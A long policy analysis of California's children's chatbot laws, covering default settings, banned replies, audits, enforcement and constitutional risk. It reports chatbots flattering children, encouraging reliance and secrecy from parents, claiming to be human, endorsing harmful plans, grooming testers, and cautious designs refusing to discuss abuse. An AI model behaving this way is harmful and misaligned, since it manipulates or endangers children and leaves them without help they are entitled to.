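Neither Adam's Law nor the toy law requires a chatbot to pause during a crisis. AB 1988, the PAUSE Act, included that requirement, but the bill stalled. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, does not list it among the notable bills that passed.

According to an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, the chatbot would have responded to a first "credible crisis expression" by warning the user that another within 72 hours would pause the conversation. After the second, it would have stopped replying until a human moderator had reviewed what the user wrote. The bill, as posted on GovBuddy, required operators to judge such statements in context, not by keywords alone, and counted threats to harm other people as crisis expressions.

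The bill's findings cited crisis counselling research showing that a pause can interrupt rumination and reduce impulsivity. An earlier draft set the pause at 20 minutes. The later draft had it last until the moderator had finished, with no deadline, so a user could have waited all night if a small company had no night staff. Crisis line details would have stayed on the screen, but the chatbot would have stopped replying just after someone confided in it. Adam's Law avoids this risk by letting the conversation continue, even if the chatbot's replies are part of the problem.

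### Settings that only a parent can change

The default settings apply to every child from the first conversation. Some of them depend on whether the child has turned 16.

| Setting | Under 16 | 16 or 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent conversational memory | Off | Off, unless the operator has guardrails against the risks of memory |
| Saved conversations that the child can reopen | Probably count as memory, so off | Allowed, if the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile |
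| Push notifications | Off | Off |
| Longest single session | One hour | One hour |
| Daily total across an operator's companion chatbots | Two hours | Two hours |
| Parent's power to block access entirely | Operator must offer it | Operator may offer it |

The memory rule for older teenagers is badly drafted. The law first requires operators to disable memory for every child, then prohibits providing it "by default" to 16- and 17-year-olds "unless" the operator has effective guardrails. The second provision makes sense only if an operator with guardrails may leave memory on. The guardrails can stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier conversations on high-risk topics, or they can be technical controls backed by research, such as limits on the number of exchanges in a conversation.

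These guardrails address a weakness that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, when it said ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations as the effects of safety training wore off. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can have the same problem from one day to the next. If a boy has spent a week persuading it to treat his diet as an athlete's regime, it starts the next conversation with that assumption.

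The law exempts saved conversations from its definition of memory only for users aged 16 or 17. This implies that a 14-year-old can't return to yesterday's conversation about an essay unless a parent turns memory on. An operator might rely on a separate exemption for information needed to "enable user preferences", including educational settings, but a whole conversation is more than a preference.

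Under the enacted law, turning memory off stops the chatbot from using old conversations in new ones but doesn't delete them. The June draft of the bill would have put children in an "ephemeral mode" by default, in which the operator would permanently delete conversations within 48 hours. The enacted law also lets operators carry over information necessary for a child's safety, so a chatbot can still take account of a suicidal remark from the week before.

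According to Tobey and colleagues, no other US state has default time limits like these. The one-hour limit may be easy to get around, because the law doesn't define how long a break must last to end a "single continuous usage session". If closing the app for a minute is enough, the one-hour limit does little more than encourage children to stop, and only the daily limit firmly restricts their use.

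A parent who links an account can change every default, including the time limits. Operators must promote these controls through reminders and tutorials, and by 1 January 2028 they must test with children and parents whether people can find and use them. But the law doesn't specify how an operator should check that the linked adult is a parent, so a teenager may try to create a second account and link it as her parent's.

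Children without a linked parent can't change the defaults. This includes 17-year-olds whose parents don't set up the link, and even those whom a court has emancipated, or made legally independent. The law's definition of "parent" excludes an emancipated child's actual parents and puts nobody in their place, so an emancipated 17-year-old may have to wait until she turns 18 to use a chatbot for more than two hours.

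### Replies that operators must try to prevent

The table groups most of the replies on the law's list, which also includes the rule against diagnosing or treating a child.

| Group | Replies |
|---|---|
| Dangerous encouragement | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others |
| Secrecy | Discouraging a child from taking a health or safety concern to a professional or suitable adult; encouraging a child to get around parental controls or hide their use |
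| Sexual and romantic content | Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with a child, or depicting anyone in it; expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child |
| Feelings and special understanding | Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion; claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship |
| Flattery and reliance | Giving praise out of proportion to the context; encouraging reliance for emotional support; discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often |
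| Selling | Presenting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship; showing advertisements in the chat that break the advertising rules |

Many of these items match complaints that parents made to state attorneys general. In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 42 attorneys general described chatbots that told children to hide a romantic relationship from their parents. Parents also reported that one chatbot claimed to be a real person who felt abandoned, and that another told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to conceal it. The attorneys general didn't establish how common such conversations were.

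The law's list restricts excessive praise but has no item on cruelty, so it doesn't clearly cover some of the reported behaviour. Chatbots had told children that they had no friends, or that people came to their birthday only to mock them. An operator would have to address cruelty through its risk assessment, which covers severe psychological harm, but Adam's Law doesn't let families sue over a poor risk assessment.

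The word "encouraging" may leave a larger gap, because an operator could argue that a factual answer is not encouragement. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege that ChatGPT gave their son information that helped him end his life. A court might well reject the operator's argument if the conversation had shown that the child was suicidal, and the crisis protocol separately covers statements that promote suicide. Still, the legislature could have removed the doubt by adding "or assisting".

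The sexual content rules cover less than they appear to, because "obscene matter" is a narrow category in California's criminal law that excludes material with serious literary or artistic value. A chatbot that wrote a sex scene between two adult characters for a 15-year-old might not break the rule. SB 300 would have covered all sexually explicit material. In *State Senate Advances Legislation Strengthening California's Landmark Protections for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy supported the bill, arguing that it isn't good enough for companies to claim they made reasonable efforts. But an absolute duty could push companies towards excluding children from general-purpose assistants, as AB 1064 might have.

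The ban on romantic interest goes further, applying even when the conversation isn't sexually explicit. It addresses a real business practice. The same press release cites leaked internal documents in which Meta's standards allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors.

The rules on emotion allow a chatbot to be kind. It can tell a child that her day sounds awful and ask whether she has talked to her aunt. It shouldn't tell her that it understands her better than anyone else does, or that she should always bring her troubles to it first. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adolescents preferred the chatbot that promised always to be there. That promise comes close to encouraging reliance, so operators that follow these rules may end up with a less popular product.

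In August, legislators dropped the ban on expressing emotional attachment. It would probably have added little, because the list already covers claims to be capable of emotion, and a chatbot that tells a child it will miss her is implying that it has emotions.

None of these rules stops a chatbot from giving a child age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying or other unsafe circumstances. Without that exception, a cautious operator might have made its chatbot refuse to discuss these subjects, even when a child needed answers about them.

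### Advertising and data

Adam's Law lets operators show advertisements to children but restricts how operators choose the ads. They can't use cross-context behavioural advertising, which relies on a person's activity on other companies' sites and apps. They also can't target a child using personal information from her conversations. They may, however, use her age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services that she expresses in the current session, but not to build a profile of her.

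If a girl asks about running shoes, the operator may show her an advertisement for running shoes while she is still chatting. It can't use the conversation to show her another shoe advertisement the next day, or to offer her a makeover because she wrote that she feels ugly. Every advertisement needs a clear label. If she explicitly asks which shoes to buy, the chatbot can recommend a pair without breaking the rule on advertising in the chat.

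Operators can't sell a child's personal information gathered through the chatbot. They may use or share it only as necessary to provide a product the child requested, protect safety and security, or comply with the law and defend legal claims. The statute doesn't mention using children's conversations to train new models. Training is hard to describe as "necessary" because the operator's existing chatbot works without the new data, though an operator could call training part of maintaining the product.

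The law also bans dark patterns (designs that substantially impair a user's choices) in the features and controls it requires. For example, an operator couldn't hide the time limits under several layers of menus, or make the button that turns memory off much harder to see than the one that turns it on.

### A 15-year-old's evening

Suppose Nadia is 15 and uses a general-purpose assistant on her phone one evening in September 2027. The phone's age signal puts her in the 13-to-15 age bracket. Her father has linked his account to hers and kept the default settings.

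Suppose a child asks a chatbot for help with chemistry, then starts to write about a friend who has stopped speaking to her. The chatbot can sympathise and suggest what to say to the friend. Its operator should take measures to prevent it from telling her that it is the only one who really understands her.

If a child asks the chatbot to play her boyfriend, it should decline. If she asks which running shoes are good for wide feet, it can recommend some, and a labelled advertisement can appear beside the answer, but the operator can't use her loneliness to choose that advertisement.

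Suppose a girl tells a chatbot that she wants to die and plans to act on it tonight. Both laws require the chatbot to refer her to a crisis line. If the operator determines that the threat is credible and imminent, it must also notify her father or give her a way to connect directly to the crisis line. It may well do both. If she had written earlier that evening that her father hits her, the operator should give her the direct connection and not notify him.

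Nadia's two hours run out at half past nine, and the daily limit has no exception for a crisis. But the limit covers only time spent "chatting", so the operator can close the conversation and leave the crisis connection on the screen, and it should do so because it has a duty to provide timely support. The assistant won't send a notification the next morning to ask how she is, because push notifications are off. If Nadia opens the app herself, the operator can let the assistant take account of what she wrote, because that information is necessary for her safety.

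If Nadia moved to another company's chatbot at half past nine, her father wouldn't know unless he had linked an account there too.

### How chatbots treated teenage testers

Several groups tested chatbots in 2025 by posing as teenagers. The most useful test for judging the law's list came from the psychiatrist Andrew Clark, in *JMIR Mental Health*. Clark presented three fictional teenagers to each of ten therapy or companion chatbots, and each teenager asked the chatbot to endorse two bad ideas. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of the 60 requests, or 32%. Four chatbots endorsed at least half of their six ideas, and none opposed all six.

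The chatbots did best when the danger was obvious. All ten opposed a teenager's wish to try cocaine, but nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her room for a month, and three supported a 14-year-old's wish to date a 24-year-old teacher. The girl's case shows another gap in Adam's Law. The law's list has no item on isolation, although Padilla's office describes the law as covering replies that promote isolation from friends and family. The list covers only related behaviour, such as encouraging reliance on the chatbot or discouraging a child from telling an adult about a safety concern.

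The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for its August 2025 report *Fake Friend*. Its researchers set up accounts for invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent the same 60 prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for developers and classified 53% of the 1,200 replies as harmful. This second test used ChatGPT's underlying model without a child's account, and the prompts were chosen to elicit harmful replies, so the percentage doesn't show how often an ordinary teenager would get one.

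Two other advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults use Character.AI through accounts registered to children. In 50 hours of conversation, the groups counted 669 harmful interactions, about one every five minutes. Sexual exploitation and grooming were the most common kind. A service with working safeguards for children shouldn't produce hundreds of such exchanges, even for testers who were looking for them and could steer the characters towards them.

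Since these tests, Character.AI has barred children from open-ended chats, OpenAI has introduced parental controls and age prediction, and most companies have replaced their models several times. The tests are good evidence of the kinds of failure the law needs to address, but they don't measure how often current chatbots fail. From July 2027, operators will have to evaluate this themselves before they release a new chatbot.

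### What companies already do

Several large companies already offer some of what the law will require. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed their measures in July 2026, relying largely on the companies' own announcements.

- OpenAI lets parents turn off chat history, in addition to the linked accounts, distress alerts and memory switch that it announced in September 2025.
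- Meta offers parents summaries of their children's chats, restrictions on sensitive topics and on the kinds of chatbot a teenager can use, and daily time limits.
- Snap lets parents restrict access to its chatbot, My AI, and has blocked some keywords related to drugs.
- Google has stricter content policies for teenagers who use Gemini and teaches new users about responsible use.
- xAI has a children's mode for its chatbot, Grok, with content filters and settings protected by a PIN.

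Most of these measures help only if a parent finds them and turns them on. Under Adam's Law, restrictions on memory, notifications and time are on by default, and a parent has to act to remove them. OpenAI and Meta will therefore have to change their defaults more than their software. Meta's summaries go further than the law, which doesn't require operators to show parents what a child talks about.

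Character.AI has also tried the law's daily limit. In the weeks before its ban on children took effect in November 2025, it capped their open-ended chats at two hours a day, then lowered the cap in stages. A companion service can therefore enforce such a limit, at least for users it recognises as children.

### Do time limits and parental controls work?

The closest large-scale evidence on time limits comes from video games. In 2019 China limited children to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues analysed more than seven billion hours of play for a 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen afterwards. Their data didn't separate children from adults, so a drop among children could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that users may get around a legal limit by borrowing an adult's account or switching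 to another service.

A child can get around California's limit by using a device registered to an adult or moving to a second operator. The limit may work better on children who aren't determined to evade it. A child who would otherwise stop doing homework and chat for three hours may stop when the chat closes. Most teenagers probably don't spend two hours a day with a chatbot, so the limit will mainly affect the heaviest users, who also have the strongest reason to evade it.

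Few parents use the controls that companies offer them. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States and that about 400,000 of them, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. If the rate is similar for chatbots, almost every child will keep the default settings, and operators will seldom be able to notify a parent before a child is harmed.

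Adam's Law may raise the rate of linking because it gives teenagers a reason to want it. On Snapchat, linking a parent mostly brings more supervision. Under the new defaults, teenagers can get memory, notifications or a third hour of use only by linking a parent, and many will ask their parents to do it. Some parents will agree to everything without reading it, leaving the child with few of the default restrictions, though the operator will still know whom to notify.

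### Could the rules cut children off from help?

Some children use chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted research listing emotional comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement among the benefits users report. Time limits reduce that availability, and if the chatbot has no memory, a child has to explain her situation again each time. A parent can lift both restrictions, but children with neglectful or hostile parents may need the support most and are the least likely to get permission.

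Supporters of the limits can reply that two hours a day is far more than any counsellor offers, and that a child who needs more than that needs help from a person. They can also point out that the crisis line connection doesn't depend on a parent. These are good answers for most children, but weaker for a 17-year-old who has left a violent home. The legislature could easily have helped her by letting a school counsellor or social worker change the settings.

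Parental notice may also make children stop confiding in a chatbot. Carol Ford and colleagues tested a similar question about doctors in a 1997 experiment published in *JAMA*. They randomly assigned 562 California high school students to hear recordings of a medical appointment with or without a promise of confidentiality. With the promise, 46.5% said they would be willing to disclose sensitive information, compared with 39% without it, and 67% said they would be willing to return for another visit, compared with 53%.

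Of the students who heard a recording with an unconditional promise, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% of those who heard a promise with exceptions. So even limited exceptions probably keep some teenagers from seeking help. Doctors and therapists make such exceptions anyway, because a parent who knows that a child is about to attempt suicide may be able to prevent it. Adam's Law is based on the same reasoning, and its threshold of a credible and imminent threat is reasonably high.

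The warning that operators must give children is much broader than that threshold. They must tell a child with a linked account that a parent may be notified if the chatbot detects "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being". A 15-year-old could reasonably think this includes drinking at a party or skipping lunch, and avoid telling the chatbot about either. An operator can make this less likely by adding that it contacts parents only when a life may be at risk, if that is its actual policy.

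## How are the rules checked and enforced?

Under Adam's Law, operators that admit children must assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it, and outside auditors will later check whether the larger operators comply. Prosecutors can seek penalties for violations, and families can sue if a child is harmed. Most of what operators and auditors write will stay private. SB 243 relies mainly on lawsuits by injured users, and few people appear to have sued under it in its first 11 months.

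### Risk assessments

From 1 July 2027, an operator that allows child users must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Adam's Law defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Replacing the underlying language model would almost certainly count, but redesigning a menu probably wouldn't.

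The assessment deals with four covered harms that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

- physical injury or financial loss that an operator could reasonably have foreseen
- severe psychological or emotional harm, if it was foreseeable and a "reasonable child" would suffer it
- an invasion of legally protected privacy, if it is highly offensive
- discrimination that violates state or federal law

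A chatbot that encourages a girl to starve herself could cause the first two, and one that persuades a boy to spend his savings on gifts for a character could cause financial harm.

The document must summarise the results of any evaluation of each harm and describe the operator's methods at a "high level". It must cite the research and public benchmarks (standard tests that anyone can run) that the operator consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify not running other tests. The document must also describe any child safety experts who helped to develop new tests, but the operator doesn't have to consult any. The operator must take reasonable measures to reduce the risks it has identified, and document those measures.

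The June draft would have required operators to consider the likelihood of each harm, differences between age groups, children's known vulnerabilities and data from actual use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted text mentions none of these, so an operator could assess the risks to 8-year-olds and 17-year-olds together. The law still requires a "comprehensive" assessment, and a court might find that a combined one doesn't qualify.

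The assessment duty also has a gap for chatbots already on the market. The June draft required every operator to complete an assessment by 1 July 2027, but the enacted duty applies only before a new or modified release. An operator that makes no important changes after that date may never have to assess its chatbot. This matters little for companies that replace their models every few months, but more for a small companion app that its owner has stopped developing.

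Operators don't have to publish their risk assessments or send them to the state. Auditors can see them, and the Attorney General could subpoena one during an investigation.

### What auditors check

Operators already in the market must have their first child safety audit by 1 January 2029, and those that start after that date must have one before they launch. Further audits follow every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

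An operator must undergo an extra audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. This puts the most scrutiny on the riskiest changes, but it also gives a company that wants to release quickly a reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased.

The auditor assesses the operator's "internal controls, processes, and systems" and reports whether the operator has followed its policies. The report must describe the measures against covered harms, the testing of those measures, any material departures from the law, and the senior staff responsible for compliance. Several campaign groups tested chatbots in 2025 by posing as 13-year-olds, but the law doesn't require auditors to do any testing of their own. An auditor could rely on the operator's test results.

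Auditors can see all the documents they reasonably need, and the operator must keep these documents while the chatbot is available and for five years afterward. To protect trade secrets, privacy or security, the operator can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises.

The operator also writes the summaries that others see, as the table shows.

| Document | Who receives it | When |
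|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The auditor, if needed for the audit | No duty to file or publish it |
| Full audit report | The operator; the Attorney General on request, "for cause" | Within 30 business days of the request |
| Summary of the audit | The Attorney General | Within 30 business days of the operator receiving the audit |
| High-level summary | The public, on the operator's website | Within 90 days of the operator receiving the report |

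A company officer must attest that the summary for the Attorney General is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. If the Attorney General requests the full report, the operator can redact trade secrets and private information but must explain what it has withheld. The report stays confidential, although the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law. The confidentiality rule mentions only the report, so it is unclear whether a journalist could obtain the summary through a public records request.

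### Two audit sections and AB 1405

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, both numbered 21814. The first applies unless another bill, AB 1405, became law and took effect by 1 January 2027, in which case the second applies.

Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has no special effective date, so under the ordinary rule the bill should take effect on 1 January 2027, just in time. The second version should therefore apply.

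The second version leaves out the first version's detailed rules on auditors' independence and competence. It also doesn't require the report to list the auditors, disclose their conflicts of interest or explain their methods, and the lead auditor doesn't have to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The official digest of Adam's Law mentions the perjury requirement, but that requirement is only in the first version, which probably won't apply.

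AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, it bans unregistered auditors from conducting audits required for compliance with state law. Registered auditors can't evaluate their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor who worked for the operator on the subject of the audit can't take part in the audit for 12 months afterward. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry.

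Licensed accountants and their firms satisfy AB 1405's independence and reporting requirements if they follow their own professional standards. The California Society of Certified Public Accountants had argued that accountants already worked under suitable rules.

Most operators will need to complete their first audit in 2028 to meet the deadline, but the auditor registry may not open until that deadline. AB 1405's standards apply only to registered auditors, and the second version of section 21814 has no detailed standards. Adam's Law defines a child safety audit as one done by an "independent third-party auditor", but neither law would define independence for an auditor working in 2028. The agency could fix this by opening the registry early.

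AB 1405 also requires auditors to tell the operator what they couldn't examine and how to correct each deficiency. These are probably the most useful parts of an audit for an outsider, but the operator doesn't have to include them in the summary for the Attorney General.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the registry was a first step towards requiring more audits. She also said that safety audits work best when auditors have a defined standard. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and no established standard for companion chatbots appears to exist yet. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects further rules soon and told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

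### Reports on suicide prevention

Starting on 1 July 2027, SB 243 requires every operator, including small companies and adult-only services, to report annually to the Office of Suicide Prevention. Each report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, so the first should cover 2026. The office must post data from the reports on its website.

The referral figures will be hard to interpret. If one operator makes 4,000 referrals among 2 million users and another makes 10,000 among 100 million, the first has a rate 20 times as high, perhaps because its users are more distressed or because its software detects distress better. Readers won't be able to calculate these rates from the reports, because SB 243 allows the reports to include "only" the listed information, which doesn't cover the number of users.

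Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, notes that SB 243 gives no guidance on which methods are suitable, so two companies may count the same conversation differently.

### Complaints and conversation records

From July 2027, Adam's Law requires operators that allow children to use their chatbots to let outsiders report incidents to them directly. The Attorney General must also set up a separate channel for consumer complaints about companion chatbots by 1 January 2028.

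A teacher who notices that a chatbot is encouraging a pupil to skip meals could use either channel. The law doesn't set a deadline for a reply or require anyone to publish the complaints. The June draft would have let people who reported incidents to an operator see other reports, which might have helped them find out that a problem was widespread. The Attorney General's channel is probably more valuable, because a pattern of complaints could give the office cause to request an audit report.

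Operators must also preserve conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in an exportable form. This duty begins when the operator notifies a parent of an imminent threat, or when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed based on conversations with the chatbot. The operator can't delete the child's account while it is associated with those records.

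The duty to preserve records refers only to an operator that "has provided notice". An operator that responds to an imminent threat with the crisis line instead of notice may therefore not have to keep the conversation unless it later learns of serious harm. A court could read "notice" more broadly, but operators could cite the text to justify deleting evidence that a family might need.

The three-year retention period may also be too short. California generally pauses the deadline for a child's lawsuit until the child turns 18, so someone harmed at 13 could still sue after the operator had lawfully deleted the records. Once a lawsuit begins or is likely, the ordinary rules on preserving evidence also apply.

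### Penalties

The Attorney General, district attorneys and some county and city lawyers can sue operators under Adam's Law. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The law sets no penalty for an operator that broke a rule despite taking reasonable care.

If a software update turns on push notifications for 1,000 children whose parents haven't allowed them, the operator faces a maximum penalty of $5 million (1,000 × $5,000) for negligence or $15 million for a deliberate violation. If the same update also removes the one-hour session limit, a court could find two violations per child, which would double both maximums.

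Counting violations is harder when a duty recurs. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition argued that each missed AI notice would be a separate violation. On that reading, an operator that negligently failed to show ten notices to each of the 1,000 children could owe up to $50 million. A court might instead treat the faulty notice system as one violation per child, which would keep the maximum at $5 million. The law sets no minimum penalty.

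It is also unclear how to count "affected" children when the violation is a missing audit or a vague safety policy. A prosecutor could argue that every child who used the chatbot was affected, and the operator could argue that none was.

SB 243 has no civil penalties of its own. Prosecutors can probably still enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices that break other laws and allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Adam's Law stops private parties, but not prosecutors, from suing under the Unfair Competition Law over violations of Adam's Law.

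### Two rights to sue

Both laws include a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue without waiting for the state. The two rights differ in most other respects.

| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone who "suffers injury in fact" | A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf |
| Which duties | All of SB 243's duties | Crisis protocol, safeguards, default settings, AI notices and harmful replies |
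| Damages | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Actual damages |
| Minimum harm | None beyond injury in fact | More than $1,000 for financial harm; "serious emotional distress" for emotional harm |
| Other relief | Court orders, lawyers' fees and costs | The same, plus any other relief the court considers proper |

SB 243's right to sue is easier to use because an injured person doesn't have to prove a large loss. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in 2025 that the right had drawn attention because it could lead to significant damages claims. An operator that never displayed the suitability notice could in theory face claims of $1,000 each from a million users, but few of them could show that the missing notice had injured them.

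Under Adam's Law, families can't sue over a poor risk assessment, a missing audit, an incorrect age check or the sale of a child's data. Only prosecutors can enforce those duties. Families can sue over harm from chat advertisements that break the advertising rules, because the law's list of harmful replies includes such advertisements. A family suing over a harmful reply might still be able to obtain the operator's risk assessment as evidence that the operator knew of the danger.

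Adam's Law gives a right to sue to a child who suffers harm and to a parent acting for that child, but it does not mention the parents' own loss. This wording suits cases where the child is alive better than cases where the child has died. If the child has died, California's general rules probably let the child's estate bring the claim. Parents can also sue for wrongful death under ordinary law, as the Raines have done.

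### TechNet's complaint about overlap

TechNet told the Assembly privacy committee that operators would face "three overlapping enforcement pathways" over a single interaction with a child: private lawsuits under SB 243, private lawsuits under the new bill, and suits by prosecutors. It objected that the bill provided no way to combine them or offset one award against another.

Suppose an operator never sets up a crisis protocol, and a suicidal 15-year-old gets no referral, hurts herself and needs $20,000 of treatment. Her family could sue under both laws, because both require a protocol. A prosecutor could also seek a penalty of up to $5,000 or $15,000 for violating Adam's Law.

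Under both statutes, the remedies add to those in other laws. But courts generally don't let people recover the same loss twice, so the family would collect the $20,000 once, plus legal fees. The prosecutor's penalty serves a different purpose and goes to the state or the prosecutor's office. The overlap could still make operators defend more claims.

Legislators later reduced the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties towards known minors. They also removed punitive damages from Adam's Law, but families can still seek them in an ordinary injury suit if they can prove malice, oppression or fraud.

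### Enforcement so far

The clearest sign of a suit under SB 243 came on 4 December 2026. According to Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026), a mother alleges that her 9-year-old daughter could use sexually explicit role-play on the app PolyBuzz, which had no age verification. The allegations are unproven. The suit seeks damages for emotional distress and invokes "California's new chatbot law", which is most likely SB 243 because Adam's Law had not taken effect.

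If the suit does rely on SB 243, it could test the statute's main weakness. PolyBuzz's developer could argue that the rules on sexual content didn't apply because it didn't know the girl was a minor. Those rules also don't cover every explicit story. The case against Google could also test whether a company that only distributes a chatbot app is an operator.

The state doesn't appear to have taken any public action under SB 243 in 2026. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. But his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), concerns cybersecurity incidents and the unsafe testing of advanced models, not conversations with children. The office had subpoenaed OpenAI in late September over the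 same kind of incident, and said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

Kentucky's 2026 lawsuit against Character.AI's owner was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Since Kentucky has already sued, preparation time alone doesn't explain California's lack of visible action. However, SB 243 gives prosecutors little help, because it has no penalties of its own and its first annual reports aren't due until 2027.

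### Too weak or too harsh?

The main arguments that enforcement is too weak concern secrecy and delay. The 42 attorneys general who wrote to AI companies in December 2025 wanted outsiders to be able to test chatbots before release and publish the results without the company's approval. They also wanted public logs of incidents. Adam's Law requires neither, and it dropped the June draft's plan to give researchers access to anonymised audit data. The first audits aren't due until 18 months after the main duties begin.

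Publishing a full audit report could reveal trade secrets or show people how to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and companies may be more candid with an auditor if the public won't see the result. The delay gives the state time to build the registry and auditors time to develop standards. None of this explains why the operator, rather than the auditor, should write the public summary.

Business groups thought the checks went too far. TechNet argued that outside audits are expensive and "do not necessarily produce better safety outcomes" than good internal testing. The Chamber's coalition said audits under European law had become a continuous loop, and called the liability rules excessively punitive. The two-year audit cycle and the removal of punitive damages address much of this criticism. Large penalties remain possible, but only for negligent or intentional violations, and a family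 must prove actual harm.

The penalties are large enough to deter most companies, if someone discovers the violation. For the first 18 months, discovery will depend on complaints, leaks, lawsuits and outside researchers. After that, the Attorney General will have the audit summaries but can request a full report only "for cause", and an operator that writes its own summary has little reason to include anything that would justify a request.

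## Are the rules too vague to follow, and would they survive in court?

Most of Adam's Law would probably survive a court challenge. The rule on flattery is vulnerable because people will disagree about how to apply it, and so is the requirement to assess risks, because a federal appeals court has already blocked a similar duty in another California law. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued to block Adam's Law, although technology companies were fighting several of California's social media laws.

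Critics complain that terms are unclear, that rules cover too much, and that rules restrict speech. A rule can have one of these faults without the others. The two-hour daily limit is clear, but it interrupts work on a chemistry essay as well as conversations with a simulated friend. The ban on expressing romantic interest in a child is narrow and fairly clear, but it still controls what a chatbot may write. Legislators can define an unclear term or add exceptions to a broad rule, but better drafting won't necessarily resolve an objection that a rule restricts speech.

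### The vagueness test

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process bars laws so vague that people can't tell what they forbid. The most relevant recent ruling concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on online services that children are likely to use. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued to block it. The case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California.

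Writing for that court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Smith (2026) explained that a law is too vague if it doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits. A law also fails if it invites arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement. Courts apply the test more strictly when a law affects speech, because people who are unsure what it prohibits tend to avoid even speech it allows. An operator that isn't sure how far its chatbot may comfort a grieving child might have it reply with only a phone number.

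The Design Code barred companies from using a child's personal information in ways they knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. California's lawyers gave easy examples, such as using the information to recommend tobacco or gambling. The court asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings, on which the law gave no guidance. Because the rule referred to "a child", a company with millions of young users might also be liable whenever one of them reacted badly. The court accepted that a knowledge requirement can make a law clearer, but this one didn't, because companies still couldn't tell what they were supposed to know. It kept the rule blocked while the case continues.

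### Five disputed phrases

The examples below are invented. They show where five phrases in Adam's Law are easy to apply and where they aren't.

| Phrase | Clear case | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| "Excessive praise or flattery" | A boy shares a four-line poem, and the chatbot calls him the best writer of his generation | A girl who has failed five spelling tests gets 6 out of 10, and the chatbot calls her a star |
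| "Reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support" | The chatbot tells a girl to stop confiding in her sister and confide in it instead | After a boy describes his parents' divorce, the chatbot offers to talk whenever he likes |
| Severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child" | For weeks, the chatbot tells a 12-year-old that all her classmates despise her | The operator retires a character, and a lonely 13-year-old who talked to it every day sleeps badly for a month |
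| "Reasonable measures" | An operator admits children without ever testing whether its chatbot will simulate romance | Tests show that a safeguard fails in one long conversation out of 200, and the operator releases the chatbot anyway |
| "Substantial modification" | The operator replaces the underlying language model | A small weekly update makes the chatbot slightly warmer |

The rule on praise or flattery replaced a draft ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the draft was too vague to comply with, would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The enacted rule covers only praise that is "disproportionate to the context", which is better because it gives operators something to measure the praise against. The best reading is that praise breaks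 the rule when it goes far beyond anything a sensible teacher would say about the same work, so a chatbot could still call a child a star for a spelling test.

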